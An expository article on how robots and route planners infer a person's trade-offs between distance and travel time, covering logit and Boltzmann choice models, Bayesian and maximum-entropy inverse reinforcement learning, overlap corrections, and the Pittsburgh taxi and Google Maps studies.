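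The planner therefore has to keep many partial paths. Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem on graphs is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast on every large map. On graphs of 2,000 points, their planner took about 250 times as long as an ordinary search when it kept up to 50 partial paths per point, though still under three seconds. When it also used an estimate for the rest of the path, as in A*, it took less than 35 times as long, or under half a second. Using the same estimate but keeping only five partial paths per point gave close to optimal results with a negligible slowdown. The planner is fast enough for planning one route, but a robot inferring weights may need to run it hundreds of times.

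The weighted maximum also changes what the robot can tell the person. The multiplier of 1.2 isn't an exchange rate, even though its units are minutes per kilometre. On D the time is the larger number, so this person would not give up even a second to shorten the route. Another half a kilometre would make D no worse for them, but an extra minute would count in full.

### Targets and "good enough"

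People may also stop looking once a route is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called the standard they apply an aspiration level. If the person wants a drive of at most 11.5 km and 15 minutes, D is the only one of the five routes that qualifies.

Shaikh and Goodrich build their intent threshold margin on this idea. A path with normalised scores p qualifies for a person's targets I when, for every objective k,

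pₖ ≥ Iₖ − εₖ

where εₖ is the amount by which the system has lowered the target. All the ε start at zero. The program then lowers every target in steps of 15 per cent of its original value and ranks the paths by the step at which they first qualify.

If we scale each objective from 0 for the worst of A, B and C to 1 for the best, the targets of 11.5 km and 15 minutes become about 0.08 and 0.75. D qualifies immediately. B scores 0.67 on time, so it qualifies after we lower the targets by one step. A and C each score 0 on one objective, so they qualify only after seven steps, when the targets have fallen below zero.

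*Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2017) matched paths to a person's wishes with cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. Shaikh and Goodrich later found that this could penalise an improvement. Suppose the person's targets are 0.1 for stealth and 0.9 for speed, and the robot's path scores exactly that. If the enemies then move away, the stealth score might rise to 0.7. The path is now better for the person, but its cosine similarity to the targets falls from 1 to 0.85, and the robot may start replanning for no reason. The intent threshold margin, in contrast, stays at zero. With cosine similarity, the robot would also rate driving routes B and G as equally good, because B's scores (0.67 on both objectives) and G's scores (0.5 on both) have the same direction.

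Shaikh and Goodrich's online study used only fixed maps, so it did not test the margin in a changing world. On these maps, the two measures gave the same order in eight of nine cases. Fifty people took part, and the analysis left out two who answered too quickly and one whose data were lost. The computed rankings correlated with the participants' average rankings at 0.91, and the size of the margin correlated with those average rankings at 0.82. The median participant agreed with the system about the best path on every map.

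Agreement was weaker further down the list. On two of the nine maps, people on average preferred the system's last-ranked path to its third-ranked one. Individual ranks did not differ significantly from the computed ones for 22 of the 36 paths, but the researchers used a strict threshold (p = 0.001), which makes real differences harder to detect. The study supports using the margin to rank paths for a stated wish, but it doesn't show that a robot could infer a person's targets from the path they chose.

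### Hard limits and strict priorities

Someone with an absolute limit on one objective would also take D. If an electric car has charge for only 11.5 km, C is too long and D is the fastest route left. *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) lists setting such limits, along with the weighted maximum, as a usual way to find every Pareto-optimal outcome. But choosing D fits any limit from 11 km up to just under 12 km, and doesn't show how the person trades distance against time below the limit.

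A strict priority order is much less flexible. A person who puts time first and uses distance only to break ties takes C, and one who puts distance first takes A. Two objectives allow only these two orders, so a person who follows a strict order never takes B or D.

### The cost of a more flexible rule

| Rule | Routes it can explain |
|---|---|
| Strict priority order | A, C |
| Weighted sum | A, B, C |
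| Weighted maximum | A, B, C, D |
| Hard limit on one objective | A, B, C, D |
| Targets for both objectives | A, B, C, D, G |

Targets can explain even G, because a person who is happy with anything under 10 km and 20 minutes has no reason to prefer B. But almost any choice would then have fitted, so the fit is little evidence that the person thinks in targets. The weighted maximum has a similar weakness, because it can match every Pareto-optimal path. *Linear Path Skylines in Multicriteria Networks* (Shekelyan, Jossé and Schubert) notes that the number of such paths grows exponentially with the length of the journey and the number of objectives. A weighted sum is easier to disprove, since a choice like D can rule it out.

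Rules that explain the same route can also predict different choices for the next one. Suppose the person who took D must choose between a road that covers 13 km in 15 minutes and one that covers 10 km in 30 minutes. Under the weighted maximum, the faster road is better for every multiplier that fits D. If the person chose D because of a limit on distance, they would have to take the slower road.

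## Allowing for imperfect choices

The person who took D may have misjudged a difference of one minute rather than followed a special rule. A robot that allows for such mistakes should treat the choice as weak evidence against a value of λ if the chosen route is one minute worse than the best route under that value, and as strong evidence if it is ten minutes worse. To do that, the robot needs a choice model, a rule that gives the probability that a person with given weights picks each route.

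The most common choice model makes a route's probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Dividing by the total for all the available routes makes the probabilities add up to 1:

P(route) = exp(−β × cost of the route) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all routes

Economists and transport researchers call this the multinomial logit model. Roboticists call it Boltzmann rationality, after a formula of the same form in physics.

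β (beta) sets how strongly a difference in cost affects the choice. If β is zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows they get closer to always taking the lowest-cost route. With costs in minutes, β = 0.5 means that each extra minute multiplies a route's odds against any other route by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. A person with λ = 2 and this β would take B 79 per cent of the time and split the rest equally between A and C, whose costs are each four minutes higher. The model would give that four-minute difference the same weight on a three-hour drive, which is doubtful. In *Path Size Logit Route Choice Models*, Duncan, Watling and colleagues (2020) mention rival models that use relative differences in cost, or combine relative and absolute differences.

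*Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, by Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, describes two ways to interpret the randomness. Some models treat the person's decisions as random, while others assume that the person always takes the route they like best and that the observer lacks information. The observer may not know about the traffic lights, for example, or may have the wrong travel times. If these unknowns add an independent random amount to each route's value, and the amounts follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the logit formula. So a low β may reflect the robot's missing or wrong information about the routes as much as the person's carelessness.

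The exponential form also follows if the odds between two routes depend only on the difference in their costs, whatever other routes exist, and lower-cost routes are always more probable. Multiplying the odds of B over A by the odds of A over C must give the odds of B over C, while the corresponding cost differences add. Only an exponential turns these sums into products. The argument goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) builds on it and works out when a designer should make a machine choose by this formula, which is a different question from whether people do.

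### What one drive along B shows

The choice model gives the probability of a route for a known λ, and Bayes' rule uses this to give the probability of each λ after the robot sees which route a person took. The robot starts with some belief in each value of λ (the prior), multiplies it by the probability that a person with that λ would take B, and rescales the results to add up to 1 (the posterior). Suppose β is 0.5 per minute, and the robot starts with equal belief in six values of λ.

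| λ | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Probability of choosing B | Belief after seeing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 | 20 | 18 | 0.27 | 9% |
| 1 | 30 | 24 | 24 | 0.49 | 17% |
| 2 | 36 | 32 | 36 | 0.79 | 27% |
| 3 | 42 | 40 | 48 | 0.72 | 25% |
| 4 | 48 | 48 | 60 | 0.50 | 17% |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 84 | 0.12 | 4% |

The posterior mean of λ is about 2.45 minutes per kilometre, and about 87 per cent of the probability lies between 1 and 4, the range that the inequalities gave. The robot now considers values in the middle of this range, where B is clearly the best choice, more likely than values at the ends, where B only ties for best. It also gives some probability to values outside the range, because a person with λ = 6, for example, prefers A but would still take B about one time in eight.

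The same calculation works for D, even though no λ makes D the best route. If D is added to the list and the person takes it, the robot's mean λ is about 1.04. But Bayes' rule also produces a sensible-looking answer when something is badly wrong. If the person takes G, which is longer and slower than B, the mean is about 1.74. The warning sign is a low probability of the choice before rescaling. Averaged over the six values of λ, this probability is about 6 per cent for G, compared with 48 per cent for B.

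In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir applied Bayes' rule to the broader problem that Ng and Russell had studied. They argued that observed behaviour is usually not enough to identify a single reward function, so the answer should be a probability distribution over reward functions. Their formula scores each action separately instead of the whole path. An action's probability grows exponentially with the total reward the person could collect by taking it and acting perfectly afterwards, and a parameter α serves the same purpose as β.

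They also proved that the best policy for the average reward function has the lowest expected loss over the whole posterior. In the route example, with the time weight fixed at 1, a route's average cost is t + 2.45d, so the robot can plan tomorrow's drive with λ = 2.45 and ignore the spread. It still has to take the spread into account when it tells the person what their trade-off is.

The prior matters a good deal after only one journey. If the robot had put half its belief on λ = 1, perhaps because most drivers in the town behave that way, and shared the rest equally among the other values, the mean would be about 1.87 instead of 2.45. Ramachandran and Amir suggest priors for different situations, such as one with a sharp peak at zero for problems where most places carry no reward. They also show that when the expert acts perfectly and the robot sees the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm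 amounts to picking the most probable reward function under that prior.

A short table is enough for six values of λ, but a problem with hundreds of unknown rewards needs sampling. Ramachandran and Amir's program moves from one candidate reward function to a neighbouring one, tends to stay where the posterior is high, and averages the candidates it visits. It runs the planner again only when the best policy changes. They tested it on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated expert. One had stopped learning slightly too early, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The estimated rewards were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. This is mildly reassuring because neither expert's mistakes followed the exponential formula, but the test involved no people.

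### Carelessness and weak preference look alike

The robot assumed β = 0.5, and the result depends on that assumption.

| Assumed β (per minute) | Mean λ | Belief between 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.75 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 2.77 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 87% |
| 2 | 2.49 | 99% |

With β = 0.1, the robot assumes the person chooses almost at random, so it learns almost nothing from the drive. With β = 2, it nearly recovers the hard limits of 1 and 4. Estimating β takes many journeys, because one can't settle which value is right. At λ = 2, the probability of B keeps rising towards 1 as β grows, so a robot that fitted β to this single choice would always conclude that the person never makes mistakes.

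Even a record of unlimited journeys can't separate how much a driver cares about distance and time from how carefully the driver chooses. If u is the distance weight and v the time weight, the formula depends only on β × u and β × v. Suppose one driver cares a lot about distance and time but chooses carelessly (u = 2, v = 1, β = 0.5), and another cares little but chooses carefully (u = 0.5, v = 0.25, β = 2). Both products are the same for the two drivers (1 per kilometre and 0.5 per minute), so both drivers have the same probability of taking any given route.

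The ratio u/v can still be inferred, because β cancels. Both drivers would accept two extra minutes to save a kilometre. The robot can therefore report this exchange rate, but it has no basis for saying that the person cares strongly about travel time, or that they are careless.

Fixing the time weight at 1, as the table does, makes β the person's sensitivity to one minute of cost, but this still mixes strength of feeling with care in choosing. The number also depends on the unit, so 0.5 per minute becomes about 0.008 per second. Pitis concludes that talking about the right β makes no sense until the scale of the rewards is fixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits the same formula to choices that language models make in games, and expresses all payoffs in one unit so that β means the same thing in each game.

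### Near-copies of a route

Suppose the map software also lists a second version of the motorway route, with a different exit but the same length and travel time as C, and the person still takes B. With C on the list twice, the logit formula gives the motorway more of the total probability and B less, especially at low values of λ. The choice of B is then stronger evidence against a low λ, and the posterior mean rises from about 2.45 to about 2.64. With ten versions of the motorway route, it would be about 3.10, even though the person's choice is the same.

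Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire illustrate the problem with three paths that take equally long, two of which are identical except for a short stretch. The logit model gives each path a probability of one third, however short that stretch is, whereas one would expect about 50 per cent for the separate path and 25 per cent for each of the similar ones. This happens because the model assumes that the odds between two paths don't depend on which other paths are available. It treats the random amounts for the two similar paths as independent, but anything the observer has missed about the shared road affects both.

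Scoring each turn separately, as Ramachandran and Amir do, helps only in some cases. If the two motorway variants split at the final exit, having two of them doesn't affect the choice at the junction where B leaves the motorway route, because the score there depends only on the best way to continue. But if they use different slip roads at the start, they still count as two options.

Leaving out a route also changes the estimate. If the person took B without knowing that the motorway existed, the robot should compare B only with A, and the mean falls to about 1.95. Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated travellers who disliked travel time on a small network with 15 paths. A logit model that included only five of the paths, plus any others that somebody took, estimated that the travellers liked travel time.

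### Corrections from transport research

One remedy is to group similar routes. In a nested logit model, the person first chooses a group and then a route within it. A parameter μ between 0 and 1 controls how far the routes in a group count as one option. In Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire's example, the separate path has probability 1/(1 + 2^μ), which is one third when μ = 1 and approaches one half as μ approaches zero. But real routes rarely fall into neat groups, since one route may share its first half with a second route and its last half with a third. Duncan and colleagues say that models that let a route belong to several groups are complex to compute on large networks, and that most practical work uses a simpler kind of correction.

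That correction keeps the logit formula and adds a penalty for overlap to each route's cost. The C-Logit model, from 1996, bases the penalty on how much a route has in common with the others. In *Self-Calibrated Transit Service Monitoring Using Automated Collected Data* (2024), which applies it to public transport, the measure is the number of stations that two paths share. The path size logit model measures how distinct a route is. It divides each stretch of road equally among the listed routes that use it:

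path size = sum over the route's stretches of (stretch length / route length) × (1 / number of listed routes using the stretch)

A route that shares no road with the others has a path size of 1 and incurs no penalty, as *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) explains. In the simplest version, the model multiplies exp(−β × cost) by the path size. If C and its variant share 11 of their 12 km, each has a path size of 11/12 × 1/2 + 1/12, or about 0.54. Together they count as 1.08 routes instead of 2, and the posterior mean for λ falls back to about 2.48.

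The correction counts every listed route equally, even one that nobody would take. Suppose the software replaces the sensible variant with an absurd one that follows the motorway for 11 km and then winds about for another 30. This still cuts the path size of C to 0.54. The model then gives C too little probability, and the mean for λ falls to about 2.30. To prevent this, Duncan and colleagues give a route less influence on the path sizes of others when its own probability is low. The probabilities and path sizes then depend on each other, so the program has to find consistent values for both.

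*Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) finds the same weakness across this family of corrections: the results depend heavily on which routes are listed and how the designer defines overlap. People also may not treat overlap as the models assume. *Perception of overlap in multi-modal urban transit route choice* (Dixit, Cats and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research on urban public transport as inconclusive on this point. A passenger might even prefer a line that several onward routes share, because it leaves more options if a connection fails.

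### The LESS model

A robot arm has an even worse version of this problem, because it can move along infinitely many slightly different paths. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a choice model for this setting. It divides each path's exponential score by the path's total similarity to all the available paths, itself included:

P(path) is proportional to exp(−β × cost) / (sum of similarities to all paths)

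The similarity of two paths is highest when their features are identical and falls towards zero as the features move apart. If C and its variant have identical features and the other routes are very different, each of the two has about twice the total similarity of A or B, so the model halves their scores. The mean for λ then returns to 2.45.

Bobu and colleagues tested the model in an online study. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a path from start to goal. The control condition had two equally short paths, one on each side of the obstacle, plus a bad path that served as an attention check. The other condition added two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns. The researchers recruited 80 people, each of whom saw only one condition, and excluded three who failed the check.

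| | Share choosing the left path |
|---|---|
| Control condition, observed | 47.5% |
| Extra paths on the right, observed | 41% |
| Boltzmann prediction | 23% |
| LESS prediction | 47.5% |

The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. Only 37 people were in the condition with extra paths, so the study could easily have missed a modest error in LESS. People also favoured one of the three paths on the right, which neither model predicted. The result is still good evidence that adding near-copies of a path draws far fewer people than the Boltzmann model predicts.

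The LESS prediction depends on what counts as similar. Bobu and colleagues treated the three paths on the right as one group, but all four good paths had the same length and number of turns. If the robot had compared only those two features, it would have found all four equally similar and made the same prediction as the Boltzmann model. Similarly, a robot that compares routes only by distance and time would treat two motorways on opposite sides of a town as near-copies, although they would count as distinct under path size because they share no road.

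Better predictions of choices should also improve the inference of weights. In simulations with 1,200 sets of example paths for each choice model, the robot put more belief on the true weights when it assumed the model that had generated the paths. With the Boltzmann model, the robot learns too little from an example that resembles many alternatives and too much from an unusual one. If B, among the three routes, had ten near-identical versions and the person took one of them, the robot's belief that λ lies between 1 and 4 would rise only from 67 to 73 per cent.

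The researchers also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In one task, they had to keep the mug away from a laptop. The robot can't list every possible movement, so it compared each demonstration with a random sample of 10 to 1,000 movements. With a single demonstration of the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions across samples than the Boltzmann model when the samples had up to 100 movements, and the two were about equally consistent with larger samples. When the robot pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so we can't tell from this experiment which model inferred them more accurately.

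### How well the Boltzmann model fits people

Recent evidence supports the idea that people make fewer mistakes on easier questions. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) compares models of how people chose between two cages in experiments on probability judgement. An older model, which assumed that people guess at random 38 per cent of the time and otherwise follow Bayes' rule exactly, fitted badly, particularly on easy questions. A logit model with the same number of parameters fitted significantly better. But these experiments offered only two answers, so they can't test what happens when the options include near-copies of each other, which is where Bobu and colleagues found that the Boltzmann model fails.

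A good average fit can also hide systematic errors. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models from human judgements, objects that a fixed β models every departure from a person's preferences as uniform noise. A driver who always underestimates traffic in the town centre will take A too often, and the robot will overestimate λ however many journeys it observes.

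The model also leaves out learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality describes a failure to optimise and doesn't by itself describe exploration, so the paper adds an assumption that the person's estimates approach the truth over time. Someone who has just moved to the town may take the motorway once to find out how long it takes, and that drive is weaker evidence about λ than the same drive a year later.

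## Learning from many journeys

After one drive along B, the robot's mean for λ was about 2.45 minutes per kilometre, and values from 1 to 4 were all still fairly likely. Suppose the same person makes 20 trips between the same two places and takes A twice, B 16 times and C twice. With the same six candidate values and β still fixed at 0.5, the robot's belief in λ = 2 rises from 27 per cent after one drive to about 98 per cent after 20. The two trips along C, the motorway, are strong evidence against λ = 3, because a person with that rate would take C only about 1 per cent of the time.

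This calculation treats the trips as 20 separate decisions. If the person chose a route in the first week and then mostly drove from habit, the evidence is much weaker.

Trips between other places help even if the person never makes mistakes. Twenty perfect choices of B would leave the range at 1 to 4, just as one did. But suppose the person also chooses a road of 5 km and 15 minutes over one of 7 km and 12 minutes, so λ must be at least 1.5. On another day they choose 14 km and 15 minutes over 10 km and 25 minutes, so λ must be at most 2.5. Together, the three choices narrow the range to between 1.5 and 2.5.

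### Matching the averages

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a robot can learn to do as well as a person using only the averages of the person's journeys. The person's 20 trips average 8.2 km and 16.4 minutes. If the robot's trips have the same averages, their average cost is also 16.4 + 8.2λ, whatever λ is. The robot can therefore do as well as the person by the person's own standards without knowing λ.

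Their algorithm collects routes in the same way as Ng and Russell's. Each round finds the weights, within a size limit, under which the person's averages beat every route collected so far by the widest margin, and then adds the best route for those weights. Once the margin is close to zero, the robot stops and mixes the collected routes, choosing one at random at the start of each trip. To match the 20 trips using A, B and C, it has to take A 10 per cent of the time, B 80 per cent and C 10 per cent. (When actions have uncertain outcomes, the algorithm collects policies instead of routes.)

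Abbeel and Ng also worked out how many journeys are enough. Let k be the number of objectives, e the acceptable loss as a share of the largest possible total reward, and δ the acceptable chance of failure. It is enough to observe

m ≥ (2k / e²) × log(2k / δ)

journeys. For two objectives, a loss of 10 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this gives about 1,750. Halving the acceptable loss quadruples the number. The formula covers the worst case, and in simulations on a large grid with 64 features, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few example paths.

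The weights the program finds are less trustworthy than the behaviour it produces. In a motorway simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the program imitated all five recognisably. Most of the weights made sense. Hitting another car had a reward weight of −0.077 when the demonstrator avoided collisions and +0.234 when the demonstrator aimed for other cars. But one style consisted only of staying in the middle lane and ignoring everyone else, and the program gave the left lane −0.28 and the right lane −0.51, although nothing in that style favours left over right. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, so a robot should not report them as the driver's priorities.

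### Maximum entropy

Different behaviour can produce the same averages. Someone who takes B 80 per cent of the time and G, the 9 km, 18-minute route, the other 20 per cent also averages 8.2 km and 16.4 minutes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed a way to choose between such behaviours. Of all the probability distributions over routes that match the averages, the method picks the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread.

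A second paper on the same project, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), gives an extreme example of what this prevents. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, a model could match those totals with a very low-entropy distribution in which every trip avoids both, except one that goes in circles on the interstate.

To find the best distribution, one maximises the entropy subject to the averages and to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each path p to zero gives

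−log P(p) − 1 + c − w · f(p) = 0

where f(p) lists the path's totals, w holds one multiplier for each average, and c is the multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It follows that P(p) is proportional to exp(−w · f(p)). This is the logit rule again, with β already multiplied into the weights. If A, B, C and G are all available, the method gives B a probability of 80 per cent and each of the others 6.7 per cent. The other three are equally likely because they all cost 36 minutes at λ = 2.

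The robot finds w by adjusting it in small steps that make the observed journeys more probable. For a weight on a reward, the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) is the average amount of that reward in the observed journeys minus the average the model predicts. For a weight on a cost, the sign flips. So if the model predicts more distance than the person drove, the robot raises the distance weight.

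The table shows this for A, B and C, starting from λ = 1 and β = 0.5. The first step multiplies each difference by 0.05 and adds the result to the weight.

| | Distance weight | Time weight | λ | Expected distance | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 9.90 km | 14.2 min |
| After one step | 0.59 | 0.39 | 1.49 | 8.98 km | 15.5 min |
| At the end | 1.04 | 0.52 | 2 | 8.20 km | 16.4 min |

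At the start, the model's predicted routes average 1.7 km longer and 2.2 minutes faster than the person's, so the weight on distance must rise and the weight on time must fall. The robot stops adjusting the weights when both averages match the person's. On a road map, where each turn leads to a known place, the function the robot maximizes has no lower peaks where it could get stuck, so small enough steps lead to the best weights from any starting point.

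### Adding up routes without listing them

The gradient requires an average over every possible route. Ziebart and colleagues use dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by reusing the answers to smaller ones, to compute this average without listing every route.

Suppose B and C share their first 3 km, which take 6 minutes, and then split at a junction. From there, B has 5 km and 10 minutes left, and C has 9 km and 6 minutes. The calculation, with λ = 2 and β = 0.5, has two passes.

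The backward pass starts at the destination and gives every place a score, the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all the ways to finish the journey from there. The remaining costs from the junction are 20 and 24 minutes, so its score is exp(−10) + exp(−12). The score of the starting point is exp(−18) for A, plus exp(−6) times the junction's score for the two routes through the junction. The probability of each turn is the share of the current place's score that comes from routes beginning with that turn. The driver heads for the junction with probability 0.89 and then stays on the main road with probability 0.88. Multiplying these gives 79 per cent for B, which matches the result from listing the routes.

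The forward pass follows these probabilities from the start to find how often the driver uses each stretch of road. Multiplying each frequency by the length of that stretch and adding the results gives an expected distance of about 8.2 km. On a grid of ten blocks by ten, each pass covers 220 stretches of road instead of 184,756 routes.

Loops make this harder, because a route could circle the same block any number of times. The sum then covers infinitely many routes, and it is finite only if the scores of longer routes shrink faster than the number of routes grows. For example, a large street grid might have three ways on from each junction and 100-metre blocks that each take 15 seconds. At λ = 2 and β = 0.5, each extra block multiplies a route's score by about 0.8 but triples the number of routes, so the sum is infinite.

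Ziebart and colleagues trained on a smaller set of reasonably good paths, which was faster and limited the loops. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) proves when the sum is finite and reports that training became unstable as the costs approached zero. The Google researchers managed this by carefully choosing starting values, step sizes and stopping rules.

### The recursive logit model

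Transport researchers independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics. In the recursive logit model, which Fosgerau and colleagues published in 2013, a traveller chooses one road at a time. At each junction, every road has a known value, a random extra value that only the traveller sees, and an expected value for the rest of the journey. The traveller takes the road with the highest total. If the random values have the same form as in the ordinary logit model, multiplying the probabilities of the turns gives the logit formula over all possible routes. Zimmermann and Frejinger say the model is equivalent to that of Ziebart and colleagues. However, Ziebart and colleagues approximate the junction scores by repeated passes, whereas the transport researchers solve a system of linear equations exactly.

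The two fields also have different aims. Machine learning researchers mostly want good predictions and can try many kinds of cost function. Econometricians assume that a true cost function of a known form exists, and want estimates that approach its weights as the data grow. They use the weights to work out, for example, the value that travellers put on their time. For this purpose, each estimate needs a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample of journeys to another.

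For the 20 trips, the estimate of λ is 2 minutes per kilometre, with a standard error of about 0.32, calculated from how much distance and time vary across the routes under the fitted model. A rough 95 per cent interval is 1.4 to 2.6. With 80 trips in the same proportions, the standard error would halve. The approximation is crude when only four trips depart from B, but a range of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 is much more useful than the range of 1 to 4 from a single drive.

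The recursive logit model covers every route, so nobody has to decide which routes to list. But like the ordinary logit model, it gives too much probability to groups of nearly identical routes. Extensions that account for overlap can be very slow to estimate. In a study of cyclists on a network of 42,384 links, Zimmermann and Frejinger report that estimation took 1 hour for the basic model and 336 hours for a nested version with one more parameter.

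### The Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS devices recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks, and the researchers divided this into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, noisy or full of loops, trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403. The map had over 300,000 road segments. The model described each route by 22 totals, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns.

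| Method | Distance shared with the driver's route | Routes at least 90% the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Scoring each turn separately, then planning | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did significantly better than the others, but its lead over Ramachandran and Amir's turn-by-turn method was small. Ziebart and colleagues object to that method because its probabilities depend on where routes branch. Suppose three equally good routes join two places, and two of them begin with the same turn. The turn-by-turn method gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, and these probabilities can change for the return trip. The uneven split makes sense if the two routes that share a turn are nearly identical, but it's hard to see why it should depend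 on the direction of travel.

The weights in this study are easy to interpret because Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds of driving time, including those for a mile on a local road and a left turn. Each additional road segment counts as 1.4 seconds, which penalises routes made up of many short streets.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* reports higher accuracy, with 82.6 per cent of the distance shared and 61.0 per cent of routes at least 90 per cent the same. That version of the model added traffic reports, the time of day and a separate weight for every road segment. It was also trained on 80 per cent of the trips instead of 20 per cent, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

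### Google Maps

The Google researchers worked on a far larger scale, with a road network of 200 million states, 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation. The average drive covered 9.7 km and took 13.3 minutes. They divided the world into regions, trained a separate model for each and used 1.4 years of computing time on graphics processors.

Their method, receding horizon inverse planning, combines a slower and a faster way of predicting a driver's route. For the next H turns, it considers all possible continuations, as maximum entropy does. Beyond that, it assumes that the driver takes the single best route. The method is the same as maximum entropy when H has no limit, Ramachandran and Amir's method when H = 1, and maximum margin planning when H = 0. With a horizon of ten turns, it predicted routes most accurately and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy.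 The researchers suggest that people may think about nearby options in detail and approximate the rest, but they did not test this on people.

The paper reports a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in "route quality", which measures how often the planner's route matches the driver's exactly. The baseline is a planner that uses travel time plus hand-set penalties for things like U-turns. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent of routes, a relative improvement of 15.9 per cent. The average overlap with the driver's route rose less, from 69 to 72 per cent. The 24 per cent figure covers mopeds and other two-wheelers in only nine metropolitan areas, because the researchers had no worldwide data for them.

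In the same nine areas, the researchers compared several kinds of cost function, which shows where the improvement comes from.

| Cost function | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches, driving | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-set penalties | | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
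| A separate number for each road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and segment numbers | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The weighted sum achieves a little over a third of the total improvement for driving and about 43 per cent for two-wheelers. The rest comes from parameters that can't be described as priorities. For example, a parameter for one stretch of road can show that drivers use it more or less than its features predict, but not why they do.

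Some of these numbers don't reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large bonus for that segment, which offset the error. A robot that treated the bonus as a preference would wrongly infer that drivers like going through gates.

The choice of learning method mattered much less than the choice of cost function. With the largest cost function, the new method matched 50.3 per cent of drives and maximum entropy matched 50.1. The researchers call this difference statistically significant, but its p-value is 0.051, and the new method's lead over the next-best method for two-wheelers has a p-value of 0.122. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the researchers argue that their test is conservative.

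Another problem is that the trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so many of them were probably following a route that Google had suggested. For those drivers, an exact match partly reflects the planner's earlier advice. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* warns that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users really want.

### When drivers differ

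Both studies pool data from many people, and the pooled weights may not describe any of them. Suppose two drivers both have β = 0.5, but one has λ = 6 and the other has λ = 0.5. Over 20 trips each, the first takes A 18 times and B twice, and the second takes B five times and C 15 times. Together they take A 18 times, B seven times and C 15 times.

A single logit model fits these totals perfectly with a distance weight of −0.41 and a time weight of −0.22. Both weights are negative, which would mean that people enjoy long, slow drives. Their ratio, 1.86 minutes per kilometre, looks sensible, but someone with that exchange rate would usually take B, the route these drivers took least. If the robot doesn't allow negative weights, it infers instead that people choose almost at random. Averaging the two drivers' own rates doesn't help either, because the result, λ = 3.25, predicts B on two trips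 out of three.

Real drivers do disagree this much. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students which of seven routes they would take between two familiar places in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. No more than eight students chose the same route in any situation. Only six students chose the same route every time, while 11 used two and four used three. Because preferences changed with the situation, the researchers added separate weights for different times of day when modelling the taxi drivers, but still learned one set of these weights for all 25 drivers.

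The simplest remedy is to estimate weights for each person separately, but this needs many journeys from each person. A mixed logit model is a compromise that assumes each person's weights are drawn from a distribution over the whole population. The model estimates this distribution, which then serves as the prior for a new driver. Zimmermann and Frejinger describe a recursive version that is very flexible but requires heavy simulation.

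Another approach assumes a few types of people. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that everyone responds to the same features and obeys the same absolute limits, but that each type has its own weights. The program doesn't know which type produced each path, so it alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

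1. Given the current weights, calculate the probability that each path came from each type.
2. Update each type's weights by maximum entropy, counting each path in proportion to that probability, and update the share of paths that belongs to each type.

If the two drivers represent equally common types, a trip along A has a 99 per cent chance of coming from the λ = 6 type, and a trip along B has a 31 per cent chance. Shah and colleagues classify each path separately. A robot that can identify the driver can do better by combining that person's trips. If the same driver takes B twice and A once, the probability that the driver is the λ = 6 type is about 96 per cent.

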